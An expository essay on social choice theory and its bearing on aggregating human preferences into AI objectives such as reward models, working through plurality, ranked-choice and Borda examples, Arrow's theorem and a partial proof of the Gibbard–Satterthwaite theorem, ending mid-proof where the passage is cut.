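# Arrow's theorem, strategic voting and ranked-choice voting: what they imply for choosing AI objectives by vote

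## Voting rules and the terms needed to compare them

Social choice theory is the study of how people who disagree can reach one decision, and of what each method of reaching it gives up. Two eighteenth-century French scholars, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, founded it with an argument over how to count ballots. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since applied it well beyond elections, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence. People disagree, for instance, about whether an AI system should help with a borderline request, help but add a warning, or decline. A vote will nearly always produce an answer, but the answer depends on the counting rule as well as on the voters. With three or more options, the familiar rules can return different winners from identical ballots.

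In practice, the AI objective people would be voting on is a policy for one decision, such as how to treat a certain kind of request; a written set of principles, often called a constitution, that developers train a model to follow; or a reward model, a learned function that gives every possible response a score. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit the reward model to predict those choices, then train the AI system to produce responses that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators disagree because they hold different values, and not just because they make mistakes, giving each response a single score requires resolving their disagreement somehow. Fitting the reward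 model is then a way of combining preferences, whether or not anyone set out to choose a voting rule. Writing a constitution also combines preferences, because somebody has to assemble it from people's competing views about principles.

### Profiles and rules

A voter fills in a ranked ballot by listing the options from best to worst. A profile is the full list of rankings, one for each voter. A ranked voting rule takes a profile and returns a group decision. Under most such rules, the decision depends only on how many voters submitted each ranking, not on who submitted it.

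A ranking records only the order of a voter's preferences, so someone who finds a warning slightly better than a refusal submits the same ballot as someone who finds it vastly better. The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted this limit deliberately because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he saw no meaningful way to weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's. Ballots that ask for approvals or numerical scores collect more information, but they are a different kind of input.

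Voting rules also differ in what they return. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* distinguishes social choice functions, which return one winner, from social welfare functions, which return a complete ranking of the options. A winner is enough for choosing a policy on one kind of request, but not for building a reward model, because training uses the scores of mediocre and bad responses as well as the score of the best one.

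### Nine ballots, three winners

Suppose nine people vote on how an assistant should handle a borderline request. The options are to comply, to warn (help, but with a caution attached) and to refuse. All nine vote honestly:

- four rank comply first, warn second, refuse third;
- three rank refuse first, warn second, comply third;
- two rank warn first, refuse second, comply third.

Plurality, the rule used in most American and British elections, counts only first choices. Comply gets four first-choice votes, refuse gets three and warn gets two, so comply wins even though five of the nine voters rank it last.

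Ranked-choice voting (RCV) starts from the same first choices but requires a majority, which here means five. No option has that many, so the rule eliminates warn, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers each of its two ballots to the next option listed, which is refuse on both. Refuse then beats comply five to four.

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none.

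| Option | Four ballots (comply, warn, refuse) | Three ballots (refuse, warn, comply) | Two ballots (warn, refuse, comply) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Warn | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 11 |
| Refuse | 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 |

Warn wins with 11 points against 8 and 8.

Head-to-head majority comparison takes the options two at a time, and the one that more voters prefer wins. Warn beats comply by five to four, since the last two groups both prefer it. Warn also beats refuse by six to three, and refuse beats comply by five to four. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is a Condorcet winner, so warn is one. The three comparisons also give a full ranking (warn, refuse, comply), which is the reverse of their order by first-choice totals.

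The rules differ in how they treat warn, which has few first choices and no last places. RCV counts only the top remaining choice on each ballot in each round, so it eliminates warn before the seven second places can count. Unlike plurality, however, RCV with complete rankings cannot elect an option that loses head-to-head to every other, as comply does here, because the final round is a head-to-head contest.

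Borda and majority comparison agree in this example, but they can disagree. *Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Procaccia and Singh, 2026), gives a profile in which two voters rank four options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and a third ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. A majority ranks *a* first, so it beats every other option head to head, but Borda elects *b* by seven points to six because *a* gets no points from the third voter. An option's Borda score equals the total number of votes it collects across all its head-to-head contests (for warn, five plus six), so a large win in one contest can make up for a narrow loss in another. Condorcet's test counts only which contests an option won. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, scholars still disagree about which better represents a group, with Mathias Risse and Steven Brams favoring Condorcet and Donald Saari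 and Michael Dummett favoring Borda.

Procaccia and Singh also construct a profile of 100 voters and five options in which plurality, Borda, majority comparison and RCV each pick a different winner. The Borda winner has only three more Borda points than the Condorcet winner, 247 to 244. Teachers build such profiles on purpose, so election records are needed to find out how often the rules disagree on real ballots. But anyone who picks a rule before the ballots come in is already judging what should count as support.

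### What "ranked-choice voting" refers to

American officials use "ranked-choice voting" for one specific rule. The MIT Election Lab, like most scholars, calls it instant-runoff voting, and notes that Australians call it preferential voting and the British call it the alternative vote. Maine's statute, *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting*, sets out the count. A candidate ranked first on more than half of all ballots wins at once. Otherwise, each ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate, and officials remove the candidate in last place. They repeat this until two candidates are left, and the one with more votes wins. A ballot that ranks no remaining candidate is "exhausted" and no longer counts, so a winner can finish with less than half of the ballots cast.

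Many scholars use "ranked-choice voting" more broadly. *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) describes instant-runoff voting as "a specific form of RCV". *Variants of Ranked-Choice Voting from a Strategic Perspective* (Santucci, 2021) distinguishes five American versions, several of which fill more than one seat. Santucci complains that popular discussion focuses on the ballot and neglects the rest of the system. *Robust Electoral Competition* (Atkinson and Ganz) calls even a rule that elects the Condorcet winner a "Ranked Choice system". Procaccia and Singh consider the officials' name misleading for this reason.

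The ambiguity leads to faulty arguments. In the nine-voter example, RCV eliminates warn because of how it counts the ballots, while Borda elects warn from the same ballots, so a critic who blames "ranked ballots" for the elimination is mistaken. It is sensible to use "RCV" only for the officials' single-winner rule and "ranked voting rule" for the general class.

Even the narrow sense doesn't specify how to break ties for last place. Maine draws lots. The tie-break rarely matters in a state election, but it can decide the winner in a small panel. Procaccia and Singh give a five-voter profile in which option a has two first choices while b, c and d have one each. Removing b first makes c the winner, while removing c or d first makes b the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the rule removes all the tied options together, so a wins even though three of the five voters rank it last.

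Alaska uses RCV for state and federal general elections, and its voters have just declined to repeal it. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) reports an unofficial count of 53.52 percent against repeal. Maine uses RCV for primaries and federal offices. In April 2026 the state's justices advised unanimously, in *Opinion of the Justices of the Supreme Judicial Court* (Maine Supreme Judicial Court, 2026), that extending it to general elections for governor and the legislature would violate the state constitution, which gives those offices to whoever wins a plurality of the votes. Alaska's supreme court had upheld RCV in 2022 under a similar clause, reasoning that a plurality exists only after the final round. The same question arises with the nine ballots, where comply leads the first count by four to three and refuse leads the last by five to four,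 so a lawyer could call either one the plurality winner.

### Clones

A set of options are clones in a profile if no voter ranks an option from outside the set between two of them. The definition depends only on rankings, so clones need not be similar. In the nine-voter example, warn and refuse are clones because no voter ranks comply between them, even though they are quite different things for an assistant to do.

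A rule is independent of clones if deleting one clone never changes whether the winner is in the set of clones. Plurality fails this test on the nine ballots. With all three options present, the five voters who rank comply last split their first choices between the clones, refuse and warn, so comply wins. If either clone is deleted, the other beats comply five to four. This is vote splitting, the main problem RCV's transfers are meant to fix. They fix it here, since RCV elects one of the two clones whether or not the other is on the ballot.

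Borda has the opposite weakness, because extra clones can help their own side. If we add a fourth option, a slightly clumsier wording of comply that every voter ranks directly below the original, a first place becomes worth three points. Comply then gets three points from each of its four supporters and one from each of the other five voters, for a total of 17. Warn gets 16 and refuse 13. The redundant option changes the winner from warn to comply, even though no voter has changed their ranking of the original three options.

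Responses from a language model are often near-copies of one another, while candidates for public office rarely are. Halpern and colleagues note that when developers sample several answers to one prompt, the same substantive answer tends to appear in many paraphrases, and that the number of paraphrases reflects the sampling procedure as much as people's preferences. A voting rule's sensitivity to clones is therefore a larger concern for AI feedback than for most elections.

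### Majority cycles

Given the nine ballots, electing the Condorcet winner looks like an attractive policy. The objection is that there may not be one. Take three voters:

- the first ranks comply, warn, refuse;
- the second ranks warn, refuse, comply;
- the third ranks refuse, comply, warn.

The first and third voters prefer comply to warn, and the first and second prefer warn to refuse. The second and third prefer refuse to comply, although the first two majorities would lead one to expect the opposite. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it. A profile like this is called a majority cycle. Condorcet described it in 1785, and it shows the surprising result that majority preferences can be inconsistent even when every voter's preferences are consistent.

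Changing the voting rule does little to settle these three ballots. Each option has one first choice, so plurality ties and RCV has no single option to eliminate. Each also has three Borda points, so the Borda count ties too. If a chair forces a result by holding a vote between two options and then putting the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the outcome. Refuse wins if the first vote is between comply and warn, and comply wins if it is between warn and refuse.

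For a century and a half after Condorcet, scholars mostly responded to such cases by proposing a particular rule and studying how it behaved. Arrow instead listed properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have them. He proved that with three or more options, no ranked voting rule that returns a full ranking can meet four modest conditions at once.

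## Arrow's theorem: no ranking rule meets all of four modest conditions

Arrow (1951), in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, looked for a rule that turns every profile into a group ranking. He wanted the ranking to be complete, meaning that for any two options it either places one above the other or declares a tie. He also wanted it to be transitive: if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. The version that became standard after he revised the book in 1963 concerns three or more options and a finite number of voters. No rule that always returns a complete, transitive ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

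- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule accepts every possible profile.
- **The Pareto condition.** If every voter ranks A above B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose preferences the group ranking follows on every pair of options in every profile.

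Arrow's theorem applies only when there are three or more options. With two, majority rule meets all four conditions. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and always responds when a voter switches sides (Maskin 2024, *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*).

### Why anyone would want these conditions

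Arrow defended unrestricted domain on the grounds that people usually adopt a rule before they know what the ballots will contain. A rule that breaks down on some profiles is therefore safe only if somebody can predict that those profiles won't occur. Even three voters ranking three options can produce 216 profiles.

Arrow thought the Pareto condition hardly needed defending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could dispute it. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the condition, combined with unrestricted domain, conflicts with giving each person the final say over some private matters.

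The non-dictatorship condition rules out a dictator, which Arrow defines as anyone the group ranking always agrees with, whether or not that person has any power. If one member of a three-person committee always copies a neighbor's ballot, majority voting will always agree with that member, who therefore counts as a dictator. Unrestricted domain removes most such cases, because the rule must also handle profiles in which the same member disagrees with everyone else.

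IIA appeals to people who worry about spoilers. Maskin gives an example modeled on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty percent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Plurality puts Trump first with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. Suppose the Rubio supporters change their ballots to Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Kasich then leads with 60 percent. No voter has changed their preference between Trump and Kasich, so a rule that satisfies IIA must rank those two the same way both times. Plurality violates IIA because it reverses their order.

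Arrow at first required a transitive ranking because he thought a group's choices should be rational in the way a person's are. The economist James Buchanan objected that a group is not a person. In 1963 Arrow gave a better reason. He argued that the outcome shouldn't depend on the order in which the options are compared, as it did in the three-voter cycle over comply, warn and refuse.

### The proof

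This proof uses Arrow's own strategy of finding a group of voters that always gets its way and repeatedly shrinking it. Suppose a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, the Pareto condition and IIA, and always returns a complete, transitive ranking. We must show that it has a dictator.

A group of voters is *decisive* for A over B if the rule ranks A above B whenever every member of the group does, however everyone else votes.

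**Step one: winning alone on one pair means being decisive on every pair.** Suppose there is a group G that prevails on A against B when it stands alone. That is, when all of G ranks A above B and all other voters rank B above A, the rule puts A above B. Take any third option, C, and consider these ballots:

- members of G rank A first, B second, C third;
- all other voters rank B above both A and C, and order A and C however they like.

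The rule puts A above B, because G prevails on that split. It puts B above C by the Pareto condition, because every voter does. It therefore puts A above C, by transitivity. IIA means that only the voters' rankings of A and C can affect this result. G's members all rank A above C, and the other voters could rank the two either way. So G is decisive for A over C, wherever voters rank B.

This argument replaced the losing option, B, with C, and a mirror-image argument replaces the winning option, A, with C. Let G's members rank C, A, B, and let all other voters rank both B and C above A, in either order. The Pareto condition puts C above A, G's power puts A above B, and transitivity then puts C above B, so G is decisive for C over B. Repeating the two replacements shows that G is decisive for every pair. For instance, if G is decisive for A over C, it is also decisive for B over C, and therefore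 for B over A.

**Step two: a decisive group can always shrink.** Take a group that is decisive on every pair and has at least two members. Divide it into two smaller groups, G1 and G2, and consider this profile:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | A, B, C |
| G2 | B, C, A |
| All others | C, A, B |

G1 and G2 are decisive together, and both rank B above C, so the rule ranks B above C. The rule must also rank A relative to C.

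If the rule ranks A above C, G1 has prevailed alone, because G2 and all the other voters rank C above A. By step one, G1 is therefore decisive on every pair.

If the group ranking doesn't put A above C, then C is at least level with A. Since B is above C, B is also above A by transitivity. Only G2 ranks B above A, so G2 has prevailed alone and is therefore decisive on every pair.

**Conclusion.** By the Pareto condition, the set of all voters is decisive. Applying step two repeatedly produces smaller decisive groups until only one voter remains. That voter is decisive on every pair and is therefore a dictator.

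The last step requires a finite number of voters. Bonifacio (2026) notes in *Dictatorial profiles* that with infinitely many voters, the same conditions need not produce an individual dictator, a result Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann published in 1972.

### Proofs that start from Condorcet's cycle

The profile in step two is Condorcet's three-voter cycle with groups in place of individuals. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) builds a whole proof on that connection. With three voters and three options, there are more than 10^168 ways to assign a group ranking to every profile. IIA requires a rule to settle each pair separately. D'Antoni shows that a rule that does this and meets the Pareto condition can avoid contradictions only if it treats all pairs alike, which leaves eight candidates. Three are dictatorships and one is majority rule. Unless the vote is unanimous, another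 sides with the minority, and each of the other three contradicts one particular voter. D'Antoni gives a profile that produces a cycle for each of the five rules that are not dictatorships, using Condorcet's profile for majority rule.

The general proof does the same for any larger number of voters. It takes a smallest group that can win a comparison alone and divides its members' opinions so that the rule contradicts itself. Besides proving impossibility, this shows how to find the bad profile for any non-dictatorial rule. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend the method to ballots with ties. They also prove that some profile produces a cycle through all the options, however many there are, so the result doesn't even identify a best one.

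Sergio Rajsbaum and Armajac Raventós-Pujol give another recent proof in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. They treat the case of two voters and three options geometrically, by counting how often a closed curve winds around a point, and show that the general theorem follows from this case. Bonifacio's proof, from October 2026, shows that any rule that satisfies IIA and has no dictator overrules a unanimous electorate in at least one profile.

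### Which condition each rule breaks

Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. All five voters prefer B to C, yet removing C changes the winner, because A then beats B by three to two.

IIA compares two profiles over the same options, so the demonstration should keep C on the ballot. If the two voters who ranked B, C, A move C to the bottom, giving B, A, C, then A has 8 points, B has 7 and C has none. All five voters still rank A and B as before, but the group's ranking of the two has reversed. Borda therefore violates IIA, though it meets the other three conditions and always returns a transitive ranking.

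RCV also violates IIA. We can get a full ranking from RCV by listing the options in reverse order of elimination. On the nine ballots about a borderline request, that gives refuse, comply, warn. Suppose the four voters who ranked comply, warn, refuse move comply to the bottom. Warn then has six of the nine first choices and wins at once. Warn has moved from below refuse to above it, even though no voter changed how they ranked those two options against each other.

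Majority rule satisfies IIA because it ranks each pair of options using only voters' preferences between those two. It fails transitivity, as the three-voter cycle shows, but Livson and Prokopenko confirm that it meets all the other requirements. Maskin describes the same failure as a breach of unrestricted domain, since majority rule cannot return a ranking when majority preferences form a cycle.

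### Is IIA reasonable?

Most of the argument about Arrow's theorem concerns IIA, and Arrow's own defenses of it were weak. He imagined a candidate who dies after the ballots are in, and said that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. Bengt Hansson pointed out in 1973 that nobody's preferences change in this story, whereas IIA is about what happens when they do. With the five voters above, C's death is a reason to strike C from the ballots and recount, but it doesn't tell us whether the Borda result should change when two voters change their minds about C while C is still running.

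Arrow's second defense of IIA was that we can observe people's preferences only among available options. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied that this confuses two kinds of irrelevance. In the 2000 presidential election, the ranking of George W. Bush against Al Gore shouldn't have depended on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But IIA also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose standing with voters was as observable as any other candidate's.

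Maskin objects that IIA discards evidence about how strongly people feel. In the original five-voter profile, two voters rank C between B and A, while the three who prefer A to B rank nothing between those two options. Maskin proves that an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the options should expect a larger gap in utility between two of them when a voter ranks a third between them. On this reading, Borda elects B because the two voters probably care more about the choice between A and B than the three do.

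He therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified IIA, which lets the group's ranking of A and B depend on how each voter orders them and how many options each voter places between them. Borda satisfies this condition, but RCV doesn't. In the nine-ballot example, moving comply on four ballots reversed the group's ranking of warn and refuse, even though comply was never between them on those ballots.

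Maskin shows that the Borda count is the only rule that combines modified IIA with unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters and options, and some further conditions that nearly all familiar rules meet. The result depends on one of these further conditions, which requires that if several districts separately arrive at the same ranking without ties, its top option must also rank first when the ballots are combined. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules for three options that satisfy modified IIA and treat voters and options equally, but differ substantially from Borda.

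The inference about strength of feeling also depends on the assumption that the options are interchangeable in advance. That is plausible when an institution adopts a rule for decisions nobody can yet foresee, but not once somebody knows that C is a near-copy of B. A near-copy will appear next to the original on every ballot, so its position reveals almost nothing about strength of feeling. Modified IIA does not remove Borda's weakness to clones. Maskin's claim that his condition prevents spoilers is correct for candidates who split first-place votes, but it doesn't cover options that widen the gap between two others on people's ballots by being ranked between them.

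There are other reasons to want information that IIA excludes. The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of dividing fruit between two people. One test of fairness is whether either would rather have the other's basket. To apply this test, a rule has to use their rankings of the division with the baskets swapped, even if nobody has proposed swapping them. The political scientist Iain McLean defends IIA because rules that violate it encourage strategic voting. This is a serious practical reason to adopt IIA as a safeguard against dishonesty, but it doesn't support IIA as a principle for combining honest opinions. As a principle, IIA is much less compelling than the Pareto condition, and giving it up is the most natural response to the theorem.

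### Restricting the preferences

In 1948, before Arrow published his theorem, the economist Duncan Black showed that majority comparisons never cycle if the number of voters is odd and the profile is *single-peaked*. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favorite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The winner is then the favorite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their favorites.

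The median voter's favorite beats any option to its left because the median voter and everyone whose favorite lies further right prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for options to the right.

The nine ballots are single-peaked if we arrange the options as comply, warn, refuse, from most to least permissive. Four voters favor comply, two favor warn and three favor refuse, so the median voter's favorite is warn, which is also the Condorcet winner. The ballots in the three-voter cycle aren't single-peaked in this order, because the voter who ranks refuse, comply, warn prefers both ends of the line to the middle. Rearranging the options doesn't help, because whichever one we put in the middle is some voter's last choice.

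With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority ranking inconsistent. If one voter ranks C, A, B and the other ranks B, C, A, majority rule ties A with B and B with C, but both voters put C above A. Hervé Moulin makes the number of voters odd by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking.

This way out requires somebody to know in advance that preferences will have the right shape. Some restrictions on preferences still allow cycles. Suppose three people are dividing 100 dollars and each cares only about their own share, which rules out a great many profiles. Two of the three prefer a split of 0, 60 and 40 to one of 50, 50 and 0. Two prefer 40, 0 and 60 to 0, 60 and 40, and two prefer 50, 50 and 0 to 40, 0 and 60, so majority rule cycles. Preferences are likely to be single-peaked when one consideration dominates, such as cost or degree of caution, and unlikely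 to be when voters weigh several that conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues as evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people toward single-peaked preferences.

### Accepting a less than complete ranking

A group could rank only the pairs on which it is unanimous and leave all others unranked. This rule accepts every profile, satisfies the Pareto condition and IIA, has no dictator and never cycles, but it decides very little. It ranks only one pair on the five-voter profile, B above C, and none on the nine ballots, where the voters disagree about every pair.

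Treating the unranked pairs as ties makes the ranking complete again, but the ties are not transitive. In the five-voter case, A would tie with both B and C, even though B is above C. Sen showed in 1969 that Arrow's other conditions can all be met if only the group's strict preferences have to be transitive. Allan Gibbard then showed that every such rule has an oligarchy, a set of voters who get their way whenever they all agree. Any member can also stop the group from ranking an option above one that the member prefers. When the oligarchy is the whole electorate, everyone has a veto, and the status quo tends to survive by default. A smaller oligarchy decides more often, but only its members have a veto.

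### Tolerating rare cycles

The bad profiles might also be too rare to matter, since Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one exists. If each of 100 voters picks one of the six rankings of three options at random, any particular profile has about a one in 10^78 chance of occurring. A rule that cycled on just one profile would still be usable.

Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, proved that this hope fails for rules that satisfy IIA. Suppose voters choose their rankings independently and uniformly at random. Pick a small number ε, and take any rule with these properties:

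- it satisfies IIA;
- for any two options, it ranks each above the other with probability at least ε;
- it disagrees with every dictatorship with probability at least ε.

The chance of a cycle is then at least some positive number δ, which depends on ε but not on the number of voters. Enlarging the electorate therefore can't make the problem vanish. (Mossel counts a rule that always reverses one voter's ballot as a dictatorship too.)

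The second property is necessary because a rule can avoid cycles by ignoring the ballots. For example, a rule that always ranks "comply" last and orders "warn" and "refuse" by majority vote satisfies IIA, never cycles and has no dictator, but it violates the Pareto condition whenever everyone likes "comply" best. Mossel proves that every IIA rule that never cycles likewise sorts the options into tiers regardless of the ballots, and that any tier of three or more options has a dictator.

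Mossel's value for δ was tiny: exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C, or exp(−C × 10²¹) at ε = 0.1. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved it to a constant times ε³ and showed that, apart from logarithmic factors, no better bound is possible. Halving the distance from the cycle-free rules therefore cuts the guaranteed chance of a cycle to about an eighth. Keller's constant is still extremely small, so the theorem doesn't give a realistic estimate for any particular rule. Direct counting gives exact figures for small cases. With three voters and three options, majority rule cycles on 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6 percent.

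Uniformly random ballots are also a poor model of real opinion, because people who agree on one question tend to agree on others. Cycles are less likely when voters' opinions fall along a shared dimension, such as left-right or cautious-permissive. Mossel extends the result to other distributions in which each ranking is as likely as its reverse, and *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) proves a version for voters whose rankings are correlated. Neither extension applies to Borda or RCV, which violate IIA and never produce cycles.

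### Comparing strengths of preference

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings. Voters might grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, and the group could rank options by their median grade. This satisfies Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, since an option's median depends only on its own grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this into a voting system, and Arrow spoke favorably of grading in a 2012 interview. Grading requires voters to mean roughly the same thing by "good". Michael Morreau showed that if their standards may differ without limit, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

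Sen reached a similar conclusion about numerical utilities. Measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Suppose the first person's utilities for comply, warn and refuse are 10, 6 and 0, and the second person's are 0, 5 and 10. The totals are 10, 11 and 10, so warn wins. But utility has no natural unit, so we can triple the second person's numbers to 0, 15 and 30 without changing the preferences they describe. The totals become 10, 21 and 30, and refuse wins. Somebody has to decide how the two people's scales compare, because their preferences alone don't determine it.

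The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered preferences over lotteries as well as over certain outcomes. In the example above, a utility of 6 for warn means that the first person is indifferent between warn for certain and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of comply and a 40 percent chance of refuse. The theorem has three premises:

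1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so a utility function uᵢ represents them.
2. The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the same axioms, so a utility function U represents them.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c, where the w's are fixed weights and c is a constant. The third premise means that the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. The other two mean that a coin flip between two lotteries has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each person and for the group. A function of the list that preserves these midpoints must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights are all positive if we add a stronger Pareto condition, that the group prefers a lottery whenever somebody prefers it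 and nobody prefers the alternative.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the group violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility is still approximately a weighted sum. Disagreement about facts is a more serious problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, and that it fails when they don't.

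The theorem also leaves the weights open, and they largely determine the group's preference. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that no result of this kind can establish equal weights without first making utilities comparable between people, which Arrow refused to do. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) argues for equal weights, but its mathematics also shows that requiring a weighted sum rules out little by itself. If people's preferences are diverse enough, every possible group preference over the options is a weighted sum for some choice of weights, at least if negative weights are allowed.

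Maskin has two further doubts about adding up utilities. First, Harsanyi's utilities measure attitudes to risk, and it isn't obvious why someone's willingness to gamble should affect a choice that involves no gambling. Second, the group has to find out what people's utilities are. We can check whether someone prefers A to B by offering them the choice, but outside of lotteries there is no comparable test of how much they prefer it. If the group asks them, people have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options, where a majority vote gives them no reason to lie.

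## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: why an honest ballot is not always the best one

Ranked ballots can also give people a reason to lie once there are three options. In the earlier profile, three voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and Borda elects B over A by 7 points to 6. If one of A's supporters changes their ballot to A, C, B, then B loses a point and C gains one, so A and B tie on 6 points. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, A wins, and the voter gets their first choice by falsely ranking their second choice last.

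A rule is strategyproof if no voter, in any profile, can get an outcome they prefer by submitting a false ballot. Borda is not strategyproof, and it has plenty of company. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, which became a journal article in 1975, independently proved the following. Suppose a ranked voting rule

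- always picks exactly one winner, without using chance;
- can elect at least three different options, depending on the ballots;
- is strategyproof.

Then the rule is a dictatorship: there is one voter whose favorite, among the options that can win, always wins.

The theorem would be false without the second condition, because a rule could pick two options in advance, hold a majority vote between them and ignore everything else on the ballots.

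Arrow's theorem is about combining honest preferences into a group ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that only need to pick a winner, and it assumes neither IIA nor the Pareto condition. It therefore still applies if we give up IIA to avoid Arrow's result, as defenders of the Borda count do.

The two theorems are nonetheless closely related. Gibbard's original proof relied on Arrow's theorem, and *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) gives a computer-checked derivation of one from the other. *Arrow’s theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) proves both side by side, using nearly the same argument. *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root* (Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò) derives both from a single principle.

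### The proof

The first two steps below are Reny's. The rest follows the approach of *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018), which, like Arrow's proof, finds a powerful group of voters and shrinks it.

Take a strategyproof rule that returns one winner, and suppose that there are at least three options and that each can win. (By the argument in step one, the rule must ignore how voters rank any option that can never win, so we can leave such options out.)

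**Step one is to show that strategyproofness implies strong monotonicity.** Option A *falls* on a ballot if an option that was below A moves above it. Strong monotonicity means that if A wins, and voters then change their ballots without making A fall on any of them, A still wins.

Suppose instead that one voter's switch from an old ballot to a new one changes the winner from A to B. The old ballot must rank A above B, because otherwise a voter whose honest ranking is the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one. The new ballot also ranks A above B, because A didn't fall. So a voter whose honest ranking is the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one, which makes A win instead of B. This contradicts strategyproofness. Applying the same argument to one voter at a time proves the claim.

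Borda fails this test. The winner changes from A to B when the A supporter switches from A, C, B back to the honest ballot A, B, C, even though A doesn't fall on any ballot. The test is stricter than the usual monotonicity condition, which requires only that raising the winner on a ballot doesn't make it lose. Borda always meets that weaker condition, because raising an option gives it points and takes points from the options it passes.

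**Step two is to show that an option cannot win if every voter prefers the same alternative to it.** A wins in some profile. If we move A to the top of every ballot and rearrange the other options in any way, A has not fallen, so it still wins. Therefore A wins whenever every voter ranks it first.

Suppose B wins although every voter prefers A to B. If we move A to the top of every ballot, B doesn't fall, since A was already above it, so B still wins. But every voter now ranks A first, so A must win, which is a contradiction.

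**Step three: a group that prevails against everyone else can force the result.** Say that a group can *force* A if A wins whenever all its members rank A first. Suppose A wins in some profile even though every voter outside a group G prefers B to A. We can show that G can force A by comparing two other profiles:

| Profile | Members of G | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, the rest | B, A, the rest |
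| Second | A, B, the rest | B, the rest, A |

A wins in the first profile, because it hasn't fallen on any ballot since the profile we started with. In the second profile, every voter prefers B to every option other than A, so only A or B can win. If B won there, it would also win in the first profile, since moving A up to second place doesn't make B fall. So A must win in the second profile, where G's members rank A first and everyone else ranks it last. Changing this profile to any other in which G's members rank A first doesn't lower A on any ballot, so G can force A to win.

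**In step four, we show that a group that can force one option can force any option.** Suppose G can force A. Let G's members rank B first, and let everyone else rank C first and B second. Every voter prefers B to every option other than C, so B or C wins.

Everyone in G prefers B to C, so if C won, step three would imply that the voters outside G could force C. That is impossible, because G can force A, and the rule cannot elect both A and C when G ranks A first and everyone else ranks C first. So B wins even though everyone outside G prefers C to B, and by step three this means G can force B. This argument needs a third option, which is why the theorem doesn't apply to votes between two options.

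**Step five: the group can shrink.** Take a group that can force any option and has at least two members. Split it into G1 and G2, and consider the profile from the proof of Arrow's theorem, with any other options at the bottom of every ballot:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | A, B, C |
| G2 | B, C, A |
| All others | C, A, B |

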